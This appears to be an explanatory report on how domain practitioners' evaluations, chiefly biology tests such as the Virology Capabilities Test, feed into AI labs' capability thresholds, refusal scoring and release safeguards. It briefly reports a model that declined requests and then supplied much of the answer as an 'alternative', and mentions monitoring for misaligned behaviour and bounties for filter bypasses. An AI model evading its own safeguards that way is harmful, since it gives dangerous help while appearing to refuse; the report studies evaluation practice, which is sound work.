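# Do Evaluations Built by Domain Practitioners Reach Deployment Decisions at AI Labs?

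## What counts as a practitioner's evaluation, and what counts as reaching a deployment decision?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, run many evaluations before a release. Some of these come from other professions, such as virologists' questions about laboratory work or doctors' grading rules for health advice. An evaluation is practitioner-built if people who work in the field wrote its tasks, answers or grading rules.

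Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, distinguish domain experts, who have training or a professional background in a subject, from experiential experts, who live with it, as a patient lives with an illness. Practitioners are domain experts who do the work for a living. This definition excludes patients and clients, as well as machine-learning researchers who have copied questions from a medical textbook.

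A deployment decision is a lab's choice to release a model, withhold it, limit who may use it, or attach particular safeguards to it. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single set of model weights as two products. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 went to the general public with filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, went only to vetted people and organisations. A biologist's test could have influenced that split even if no one at Anthropic considered withholding the model.

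### The parts of a test

Here is an invented pharmacy question. A 78-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, brings in a prescription for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. What should the pharmacist do before handing over the antibiotic?

The reference answer for this task is that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin and can cause serious bleeding, so the pharmacist should call the prescriber and suggest another drug or an early clotting test. Since a model can word this answer in many ways, the pharmacist who wrote the question also writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria: five points for naming the interaction, three for contacting the prescriber first, two for proposing another drug or the clotting test, and minus five for telling the man to stop his warfarin on his own. A response that explains the interaction and proposes a clotting test but omits contacting the prescriber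 scores seven out of ten.

A pharmacist can't mark fifty thousand answers by hand, so the grader is often another language model. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the usual arrangement in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Domain experts write the rubrics that the grading model uses, and the institute calibrates the model against scores from human experts.

The harness is the software that gives the model the test, its tools and its limits, and records the result. It can change that result. If the harness lets the model search a database of drug interactions, the pharmacy question measures something different. Anthropic updated its setup for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of image-based questions about virology. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 before the update and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 after. Anthropic regards differences of this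 size as meaningless, which is reasonable, but a reader who saw only one of the two rankings would not know the difference was meaningless.

The expert baseline, the score human specialists get on the same test, comes last. The AI Security Institute lists the choices involved in setting one: how much time the specialists have, whether they may use the internet, what incentive they have to do well, and how expert they are. Suppose working pharmacists average six from memory and nine with reference books. The model's score of seven then beats the profession or falls short of it, depending on which average the test's builders report.

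### Four ways for a specialist to take part

Specialists who run an independent evaluation project choose the questions, write the rubric, recruit the baseline group and publish the results. They have no say in whether a lab runs the test or which harness it uses.

When a lab commissions a test, it wants the result, so the specialists can expect an audience and usually better access to the model. Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the firms Deloitte and Signature Science, and worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on a test of RNA design with a baseline of 57 human participants. But the lab chooses the question, decides what score it will treat as notable, and decides when a test is no longer useful. For example, Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test on evading DNA-synthesis screening because it doubts that a high score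 means the designs would work in a laboratory. That may well be a sound scientific judgement, but Anthropic is making it about another organisation's test.

Specialists have the least control when a data vendor pays them to write questions. The vendor sells the questions to labs, and the specialist may never learn which lab bought them or whether they were used in a test or as training data. There is very little public evidence about this route. Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but that statement is about crowd workers in general and does not connect any specialist's question to any result.

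Red teaming is open-ended probing by people trying to find harmful behaviour or dangerous ability. Specialists have great freedom in how they converse with the model but little say in how the results are interpreted. In Anthropic's exercise, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated them on scales fixed in advance, from 0 to 4 for uplift (how much the model helped) and 0 to 3 for feasibility. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it a zero. Anthropic reported the disagreement and decided what it meant for the overall assessment.

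### Frameworks and thresholds

Labs write their rules for how test results affect releases in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has comparable levels for chemical and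 biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it gives people with basic technical training significant help in producing known weapons, and CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones.

These thresholds describe what a person could accomplish with the model, which can't be calculated from a test score. Someone has to judge whether a score of 0.58 on a virology test means that a novice could now make a weapon. Labs sometimes name an indicative threshold, which is a score on one test that they treat as a sign, but not proof, that a model has reached the capability threshold.

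The frameworks also leave out most professions. OpenAI's covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that fails the warfarin question every time crosses no threshold in either company's framework.

### A release from start to finish

During training, a lab saves copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots. Anthropic tests several of them, including a helpful-only version without the trained refusals, because it is hard to measure a model's ability when it declines to answer. A test can change the outcome most easily at this point, while the lab still has time to train the model differently or start building safeguards.

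Staff often use a model before customers do, and a lab can decide separately whether to allow that internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" alignment evaluations before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access.

The main tests come next. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, so a practitioner's test at this stage is usually a file that lab employees run without the practitioner. Outside evaluators also receive versions of the model, and Anthropic writes that their input "contributes" to its risk determinations and launch decisions. Time is short, so a slow test can miss the release. In an account from its first year, the AI Security Institute said that a light automated check took one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that full expert red teaming or an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without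 the model, took several weeks.

Next the lab judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A practitioner's result is most likely to matter at this stage, but this is also when the people judging the risk have the most other evidence to consider, including red-team reports, uplift trials and results from earlier snapshots.

Executives sign off on deployment at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and outside specialists have no vote in either company's procedure. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI says can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployment decisions, and that officer and the chief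 executive together approve the company's wider risk assessments.

The lab publishes the system card with the model, and by then nothing in the card can change that release. The lab then monitors the model. OpenAI watches for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run Astra with tools, and Anthropic pays people who report ways around its filters. A specialist who publishes a test at this stage can still affect the filters, the access rules or the next model.

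### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on all its released models together, in which it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

Neither a system card nor a risk report is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a test turns out to be worthless, a system card loses one result, but a safety case loses support for a premise and therefore for its conclusion. A risk report is closer to a safety case because it contains reasoning as well as results. However, Anthropic allows itself to say in a risk report that a model poses significant risk and that releasing it is justified anyway, while a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough.

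Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what a safety case must assume when it rests on evaluations. It must assume that the testers have thought of every relevant route to harm, that they have drawn out the model's full ability, and that a model that fails the test task could not manage the dangerous one. The last assumption needs the most care from practitioners. A model's failure on a virologist's questions is reassuring only if the dangerous work requires being able to answer them, and there may be another way to do the work that the virologist did not think of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that judging this takes substantial knowledge of the domain. So a safety case needs practitioners to defend the inference from failing the test to being unable to do the dangerous task, which is a larger job than writing the questions.

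### Reported, weighed, binding

A test can influence a release to three degrees, and each needs different evidence.

A result is reported if it appears in a launch document. The document itself is all the evidence anyone needs.

A result is weighed if the lab says that it informed a judgement. The evidence is strongest when the lab names the judgement and explains in which direction the result moved it. The result's place in the document is weaker evidence. Anthropic puts its risk evaluations in a separate chapter, which concentrates on the ones that "most strongly inform" its assessment. A legal benchmark and two health benchmarks appear in a later chapter on general capabilities.

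A result is binding if a written rule, in force before the test, ties that result to an action. Barnett and Thiergart's outline of the evaluation process ends with such a rule, under which a model's ability to do the task triggers an action, such as not releasing the model. Very little current practice fits this definition. OpenAI's blocking evaluations come close, but they test alignment, not professional knowledge. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI explains that it first thought the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, then ran further evaluations and concluded that it did, which made stronger safeguards mandatory. The rule tied the safeguards to the threshold, but OpenAI still had to judge from the evaluations whether the model had reached it. The threshold was therefore binding, while the evaluations were weighed heavily.

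Anthropic deliberately gave up binding tests. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced "prespecified evaluations" with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests can miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. By contrast, the AI Security Institute was aiming for a set of evaluations for each threshold, with the decisive results defined in advance. Anthropic is right that tests become outdated, but outsiders can no longer check whether the lab changed its standard after seeing the score. Under this policy, a practitioner's test can strongly influence a decision, but no score on it determines the decision by itself.

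Labs can also rewrite the rules that bind them, so "binding" can only mean binding under the version in force at the time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready in time. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow unilaterally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also revising its framework.

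### Why a score in a system card proves so little

Labs publish many scores to help readers compare products, and a model's card appears after the deployment decision has been made. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026 with incorrect results in its card for HealthBench, a test that uses doctors' rubrics, and corrected them on September 22 because it had misconfigured the evaluation. This makes it hard to believe that the release depended on that score, but health results may still have played a part, since the error may have been small or other health tests may have determined the decision.

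To show properly that an evaluation influenced a decision, one would need to know what the lab would have done if the score had been different. Outsiders can rarely know this, and sometimes the lab would have done exactly the same thing. Anthropic was already treating earlier models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the matching safeguards were in place before anyone tested Mythos 5.1, and a higher score on a CB-1 test would not have added any. On CB-2, the company concluded that the model fell short of the threshold but applied expanded safeguards anyway, so a reader predicting that decision from the scores and threshold verdicts would have been wrong.

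People who watch the lab make its judgement are best placed to see the counterfactual. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that brings four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, into a secure environment on the company's premises, with agreed procedures for disputes and publication. All four specialise in AI systems, and their brief is alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

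## How does a biologists' test become a safety threshold?

To apply a capability threshold, a lab has to turn a test's percentage score into a judgement about what someone could do with the model. The best-documented example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used it to judge their newest models, but they derived different cutoffs from the same set of virologists' scores.

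### What the virologists wrote

Fifty-seven virologists helped to build the test, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared in the same week. They based many of the 322 questions on problems from their own experiments, and they tried to write questions that a web search would not easily answer. SecureBio limited the subject to practical methods that serve both legitimate research and misuse, such as culturing cells and working out why an experiment failed. It left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score therefore doesn't directly show that a model can help with a dangerous step, and someone has to argue that skill at these related methods carries over.

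Cai (2025) explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that each SecureBio test should measure one specific capability, so that a set of tests can cover the steps of one route to harm. SecureBio can then recombine the tests if a different route starts to look more worrying.

Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. For example, if a question offers five possible reasons why a cell culture has stopped growing, and two are correct, a model that picks both correct reasons and one wrong one scores zero.

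This rule makes guessing nearly useless, since five statements allow 32 different selections. It also makes knowledgeable people look worse than they are. If the judgements are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right only about 22% of the time, which is close to the average expert's score on VCT. Someone who is right 90% of the time will get all five right about 59% of the time, which is close to the best models' scores. The models are better than the experts at this test, but the difference in underlying knowledge may be closer to 90% against 74% than to the more than twofold gap in the headline scores.

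The format can also hide progress. In its card for o3, an April 2025 model, OpenAI used an early version of VCT in which the model had to pick a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. But when SecureBio tested them under the complete-set rule, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI has since adopted that rule.

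### Thirty-six experts and two thresholds

SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to set the expert baseline. Each answered questions from their own sub-area that they had not helped to write or review. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that the virologists also had internet access. Their average score was 22.1%, and the 78th-percentile score was 30.8%.

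Anthropic regards a model's VCT result as notable if it reaches the expert virologists' average of 22.1%. OpenAI uses a higher indicative threshold of 31%, rounded from 30.8%, as an estimate of the virologists' 80th percentile, so about four in five of them would score below it.

Neither company gives a reason for its choice in its card. The case for a low threshold is that a novice with an average virologist on call would already have far more help than a search engine offers. AI Frontiers complained in 2025 that companies were starting to set thresholds so high that real virologists, who have enough skill to do serious harm, would count as "not concerning enough". By definition, most virologists fall below any 80th-percentile threshold. The case for a higher threshold is that picking true statements from a list is much easier than guiding a beginner through weeks of failed experiments,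 so a model may need to outscore the average expert on the test before it is as useful as one in practice. Both arguments are reasonable, and the 36 scores don't show which is right.

In September 2026, the choice between the average and the 80th percentile made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, both far above either threshold. The choice would probably have mattered for some models from 2024. According to AI Frontiers, Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than 67% of the virologists and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at the 75th percentile. A lab that used the average would have flagged such models, but one that used the 80th percentile would not have flagged a model until the next generation.

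OpenAI's threshold also depends on very few people. About eight of the 36 virologists scored above the 78th percentile, so the threshold could easily have moved by a few points if SecureBio had recruited a slightly different group. That shift would have mattered for a model that scored 30%, but not for one that scored 56%.

Some models now score higher on VCT than any of the virologists who set the baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first to do so, and a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 was the second, scoring 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for that model, from June. SecureBio's own figure for Astra is 57.8%. VCT still shows which of these models scores higher, but the virologists' results no longer help interpret the difference.

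Some VCT scores are not comparable with these. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only the 101 questions that need no image, and the model scored about the same as the experts on them. SecureBio also runs a second version, VCT-v2, on which Astra scored 57.7%, according to OpenAI's card.

### From four scores to a verdict

OpenAI counted VCT among the eight biology tests it used to assess Astra. The table gives OpenAI's own figures. For the High level, the number in brackets is Astra's score when refusals count as successes. For the Critical level, it is the score of a helpful-only version of Astra, where OpenAI reported one separately.

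| Level | Test | Who supplied the questions or data | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | VCT (322 questions) | SecureBio | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
| High | ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | FutureHouse; OpenAI removed the answer choices | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| High | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | Gryphon Scientific with OpenAI | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
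| High | TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | PhD biologists working for OpenAI | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| Critical | Assembly of gene-therapy viruses | Dyno Therapeutics | 0.600 rank correlation | 0.528 |
| Critical | Effects of mutations on a human protein | Velocity Bio | 0.60 mean R² | 0.40 (0.35) |
| Critical | Virus entry into cells | An academic collaborator | 0.75 composite score | 0.42 (0.45) |
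| Critical | Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | Scientific collaborators | 9.40, lower is better | 13.13 (12.58) |

All four High tests concern laboratory troubleshooting. ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science. Each question presents a published protocol with serious errors added and describes the failed result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down protocols they had used, changed several steps in any that had been published, and then added subtle mistakes. The set from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, covers knowledge that outsiders would struggle to find, including answers known only to people who have tried the procedure.

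OpenAI derived these four thresholds in two ways. For VCT, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, it used the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. The ProtocolQA figure comes from 19 scientists and the TroubleshootingBench figure from 12, which leaves only two or three people above each threshold. For the Gryphon set, OpenAI took the most common expert answer to each question and marked those answers as if one person had given them, which produced a score of 80%. A group's most common answer is usually right more often than most of its members are, so this is probably a harder standard than an individual's score would be.

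OpenAI then has to connect the scores to the High threshold, which concerns what a novice could do. It hypothesizes that learning laboratory skills, especially tacit ones, is one of the main obstacles for a novice. The four tests measure whether a model has knowledge of these skills. Astra exceeded the thresholds set for three of the four tests, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution. It added that further laboratory studies of uplift might change this conclusion.

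OpenAI states which judgement the results affected and in which direction, so it weighed VCT as well as reporting it. But it gives no rule for how many of the four tests a model must pass, and it rated Astra High even though the model fell well short on ProtocolQA. Oddly, OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed, the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench, are saturated, and it may retire them. Without those two, only the pass on VCT and the failure on ProtocolQA remain. The verdict then depends heavily on VCT, along with the red teaming and earlier laboratory studies that OpenAI also mentions.

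Anthropic reasons similarly from a different set of tests. It counts a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, the model satisfied all the criteria for only one target out of ten, while Anthropic requires ten out of ten for even "low concern". Anthropic took these results, along with VCT and its other evidence, as support for the view that the model may have reached CB-1. The card gives no expert score to compare with the 0.80 threshold, so that threshold is harder to interpret than the one for VCT.

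### Thresholds from a survey

The Critical threshold concerns help for experts who want to create something new. SecureBio's questions are of little use here because they have known answers. OpenAI has turned to prediction tasks, where the model is given part of a set of laboratory measurements and has to predict the rest. The measurements are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised them during training. Practitioners contribute the data for these tests. Velocity Bio, which runs laboratory assays for drug discovery, supplied measurements for 411 mutations of one well-studied human protein.

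Most of these tasks have no expert baseline because scientists don't predict hundreds of assay results by hand, so there is no 80th percentile of expert scores to use as a threshold. OpenAI writes that setting a threshold for each of its three newest tests is "difficult". It based its preliminary thresholds on rounds of internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the test on viruses that infect bacteria, it also had a statistical baseline, which predicts new mutations from the genes and positions that mutated often in other runs of the experiment. For Dyno's test, which is older, OpenAI cites internal and external expert guidance.

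The 36 virologists took a test, so anyone can explain a score of 31% by pointing to the people who got it. The 14 experts instead gave an opinion about how accurate a model would have to be before its predictions became dangerous. For the protein test, the threshold is an R² of 0.60. R² measures how much of the variation in the results the model's predictions account for, with 1 for perfect prediction. To justify that threshold, an expert has to know how much trial and error a designer would save at that accuracy, and whether success on a harmless human protein carries over to a harmful design. There is very little evidence on either question. OpenAI publishes the number of experts but not what it asked them, how much their answers varied, or how it combined those answers with its own staff's views.

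For Astra, the uncertainty about these thresholds probably did no harm. The model scored 0.40 on the protein test against a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on the cell-entry test against 0.75, so the experts could have been wrong by quite a lot without changing the result. Dyno's test was closer, at 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI expects to revise the methods and thresholds as it learns more. That is sensible with tests this new, but it means the next model may be judged against different thresholds.

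The threshold for Dyno's test also depends on the lab. The task is to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. OpenAI gives the model 5,000 labelled examples and compares its ranking of new sequences with the true ranking. A simple use of ESM-2, an open protein model, scores 0.288, and OpenAI sets its threshold at about twice that. Anthropic gives the model no labelled examples and considers the result notable if the model's own knowledge beats ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 met Anthropic's standard, and Astra fell short of OpenAI's. Because the set-ups and metrics differ, these results don't show that Mythos 5.1 is better at biology. "Exceeded the threshold" has no fixed meaning across companies' cards, even when the same biotechnology firm supplied the test.

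Anthropic did not treat its threshold as decisive either. Mythos 5.1 also beat the 75th percentile of human participants on Dyno's RNA design task, but Anthropic still concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It calls both of Dyno's tests necessary but insufficient indicators, and it based its conclusion on experts' reports that the model had weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and badly calibrated technical advice. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but says it relies too heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts. The reviewers also question the RNA comparison, because they estimate that the human participants had two to ten times the resources Anthropic gave the model. If so, the comparison understates the model's ability.

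### How to score a refusal

Labs train models to decline dangerous requests, and some test questions look like dangerous requests. Suppose a test has N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and refuses R. If a refusal counts as a wrong answer, the score is

C / N.

OpenAI also reports a score in which every refusal counts as a success:

(C + R) / N.

SecureBio's refusal-corrected score leaves the refused questions out altogether:

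C / (N − R).

Each formula depends on an assumption about how the model would have done on the questions it refused. OpenAI's raw score counts them all as wrong, and its adjusted score counts them all as right. SecureBio's score is calculated by assuming the model would have done as well on them as on the questions it answered, so it always lies between OpenAI's two scores or equals one of them.

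This matters most for the Gryphon set. Astra's raw score of 63.33% is 38 correct answers out of 60, ten short of the 48 needed to reach the 80% threshold. Its adjusted score of 90.00% is 54 out of 60, six above the threshold. OpenAI must therefore have counted 16 refusals as correct, a category in which it includes safe but incomplete answers. SecureBio's method would give 38 out of 44, or 86.4%, which is also above the threshold.

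To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. It got 86% of the others right, so this seems likely, unless the refused questions were much harder. They may have been, because a model presumably refuses the questions closest to weapons work, and those could well be the most specialised. Still, OpenAI's decision to count this test as passed is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid underestimating a danger. The choice of formula doesn't change the result of the other three High tests, because ProtocolQA stays below its threshold and the other two stay above theirs under all three formulas.

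Under OpenAI's method, however, training a model to refuse more raises its adjusted score even though the model knows nothing new. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of the High tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The adjusted score is therefore useful as an upper limit but is a poor way to track progress from one model to the next.

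SecureBio's method fails in a different way when a model refuses many questions. If a model refuses 90 out of 100 questions and gets seven of the other ten right, its raw score is 7%, SecureBio's method gives 70%, and OpenAI's gives 97%. The 70% is based on only ten questions, and the model's refusals determined which ten. In a similar real case, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a sister test to VCT, and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. SecureBio marks such results with a warning in its charts.

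In SecureBio's tests of longer tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request and then supplied much of the answer in an "alternative" it suggested. On one set of protein-design tasks, SecureBio excluded every attempt that contained a refusal statement, including those where the model went on to earn points. This is defensible for measuring what the model knows, but not for measuring danger, because it leaves out the cases where the safeguard failed.

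A helpful-only model avoids most of these problems because it rarely refuses. Anthropic took several of its CB-1 scores from an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI used a helpful-only model for the Critical tests in areas where it had trained Astra to refuse. But a helpful-only model is a different model and can be worse at the task. OpenAI's scored 0.35 on the protein test, against 0.40 for the ordinary Astra, and OpenAI sensibly reported the higher result. Anthropic's still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its red teamers reported were more pronounced in that version.

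These differences also explain why two scores for one model on one test can both be correct. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 55.78% on VCT before adjustment and 63.11% after. SecureBio reports 57.8%, measured on a pre-release version with refused questions excluded. A reader who compares SecureBio's score for one model with a lab's adjusted score for another is also comparing two scoring rules.

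### The missing chemistry test

OpenAI's category is called "Biological and Chemical", and Anthropic's thresholds cover both biological and chemical weapons, but every automated test that either company used for these judgements in September 2026 was a biology test. OpenAI says it gives priority to biological tests, and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe than chemical ones. The closest to an exception in its recent cards is an entry on "biochemistry knowledge improvement" in the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. Astra's card has no such test. Anthropic covers chemistry through red teaming with the three experts who disagreed sharply about Mythos 5.1.

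Automated chemistry tests do exist. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of multiple-choice questions, has 408 on chemistry, and Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on them in 2025. Ho and Berg think its questions often resemble a science quiz more than practical work, so it would be a weak basis for a threshold. This is a reason for chemists to write a better test. A virology test is not a substitute, because a model's ability to explain why a cell culture failed is weak evidence of whether it can help someone make a toxic chemical.

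At the High level, the gap may matter little. If a model's biology scores already lead the lab to treat the whole category as High, that classification covers chemical requests too. But at the Critical level, Astra was below the threshold on all four biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that the whole category was not Critical. Those tests could not have detected a model that was dangerous in chemistry but mediocre at predicting how proteins and viruses behave.

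### What a high score shows

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. They judged VCT much more informative than the two other widely used public tests, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy and LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA. VCT targets practical knowledge that someone working with animal viruses would need. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors inserted into published procedures, but Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

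Even so, Ho and Berg argue that such tests are better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that does badly on laboratory troubleshooting questions probably adds little to the risk, while one that does well may or may not add much, because a written test leaves out most of what makes the work hard. If they are right, VCT was most useful before models outscored the experts, because a score of 58% removes a reason to think the model is safe but shows much less about how dangerous it is.

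The tests' omissions are mostly physical. Some sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons emphasise manual skill, which people acquire only by doing experiments and which multiple-choice questions cannot measure. Others emphasise equipment, since a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but think the first may be overstated, because virologists discussing these risks don't put manual skill above the other obstacles. They also note that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Cai adds that VCT tests only a single exchange, whereas a person with a failing experiment would come back with new results and ask again.

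Uplift trials in a real laboratory would resolve more of this. AI labs were only beginning to run them at the time of the critique, and OpenAI now lists earlier laboratory studies among its evidence. Ho and Berg warn that these trials have their own defects. They may exaggerate the danger by giving participants a working laboratory, or understate it because volunteers have less time and motivation than a determined attacker.

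Ho and Berg still did not conclude that labs should ignore the scores. Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the danger, and they thought this was largely justified. It seems right to read VCT scores the same way. If a model outscores every virologist, that is good evidence that a lab can no longer rule out serious help to a novice, but poor evidence that novices can now make weapons.

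### How much of the method labs disclose

Readers need to know how a lab produced a score to judge what it means. Ho and Berg found that labs often published too little detail about their methods for this. In one of their examples, from the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic compared people planning a weapons acquisition with and without the model, and set a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group as its threshold for significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, and the card did not specify a scale on which that score was possible. Labs do have to withhold some details, because a full description of a dangerous task could help an attacker, but the range of a scoring scale would hardly help one. Ho and Berg also note that labs have an incentive to underreport dangerous abilities, since a finding of danger brings extra restrictions.

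*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Its authors consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Two of the eight authors work at SecureBio, so people who build such tests helped write the standard. Under it, a lab states what danger the test is relevant to and which results would rule that danger in or out, and shows a sample question. The lab also reports the number of questions, the scoring method, the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. It describes the human baseline and how it recruited the participants. It also says how long its staff had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the lab can show it to an independent body that vouches for it. The standard covers only reporting,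 so a lab could meet it in full with a bad test.

Reed and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the standard with McCaslin, applied it to three model reports from spring 2025. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison shows how much labs disclosed unprompted. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. All three companies had used some version of VCT. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

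Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become worrying. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They note that this comparison is flawed because the experts took the harder complete-set version of VCT, while the model took the easier single-answer version.

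No report in the sample included an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's ability, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues caution that three reports are a small sample and that applying the criteria involves judgement. They also had the impression that reporting was improving, and OpenAI's 2026 card supports this in several respects. For each High test, it gives the number of questions, the threshold and its source, and the score with and without refusals. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had urged the company to publish more of its indicative thresholds.

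OpenAI reports that Astra scored below all four Critical thresholds and infers that the model is not Critical, but it doesn't say how it would respond to a score above one of them. If Astra had reached 0.61 on Dyno's test, OpenAI could have declared the model Critical, run more tests, or decided that one result out of four was too little evidence, all without contradicting what it published.

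## Have biology and chemistry results changed what labs released?

Labs rarely say in advance how they would respond to a particular score, so the best evidence of influence comes from past releases. Four releases have enough published detail to guess what the lab would have done without its specialists' results: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026. Because the labs released all four models, any influence must be in the safeguards and access limits that came with them.

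### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, kept the company's existing safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For chemistry and biology, that threshold is roughly the same as today's CB-1.

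Anthropic ran the same specialist tests on both models. Most were what the company calls "rule-out" tests, meant to show that a model falls below a threshold.

| Test | Specialists involved | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning uplift trial | Deloitte (grading) | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
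| Long virology task 2 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.635 |
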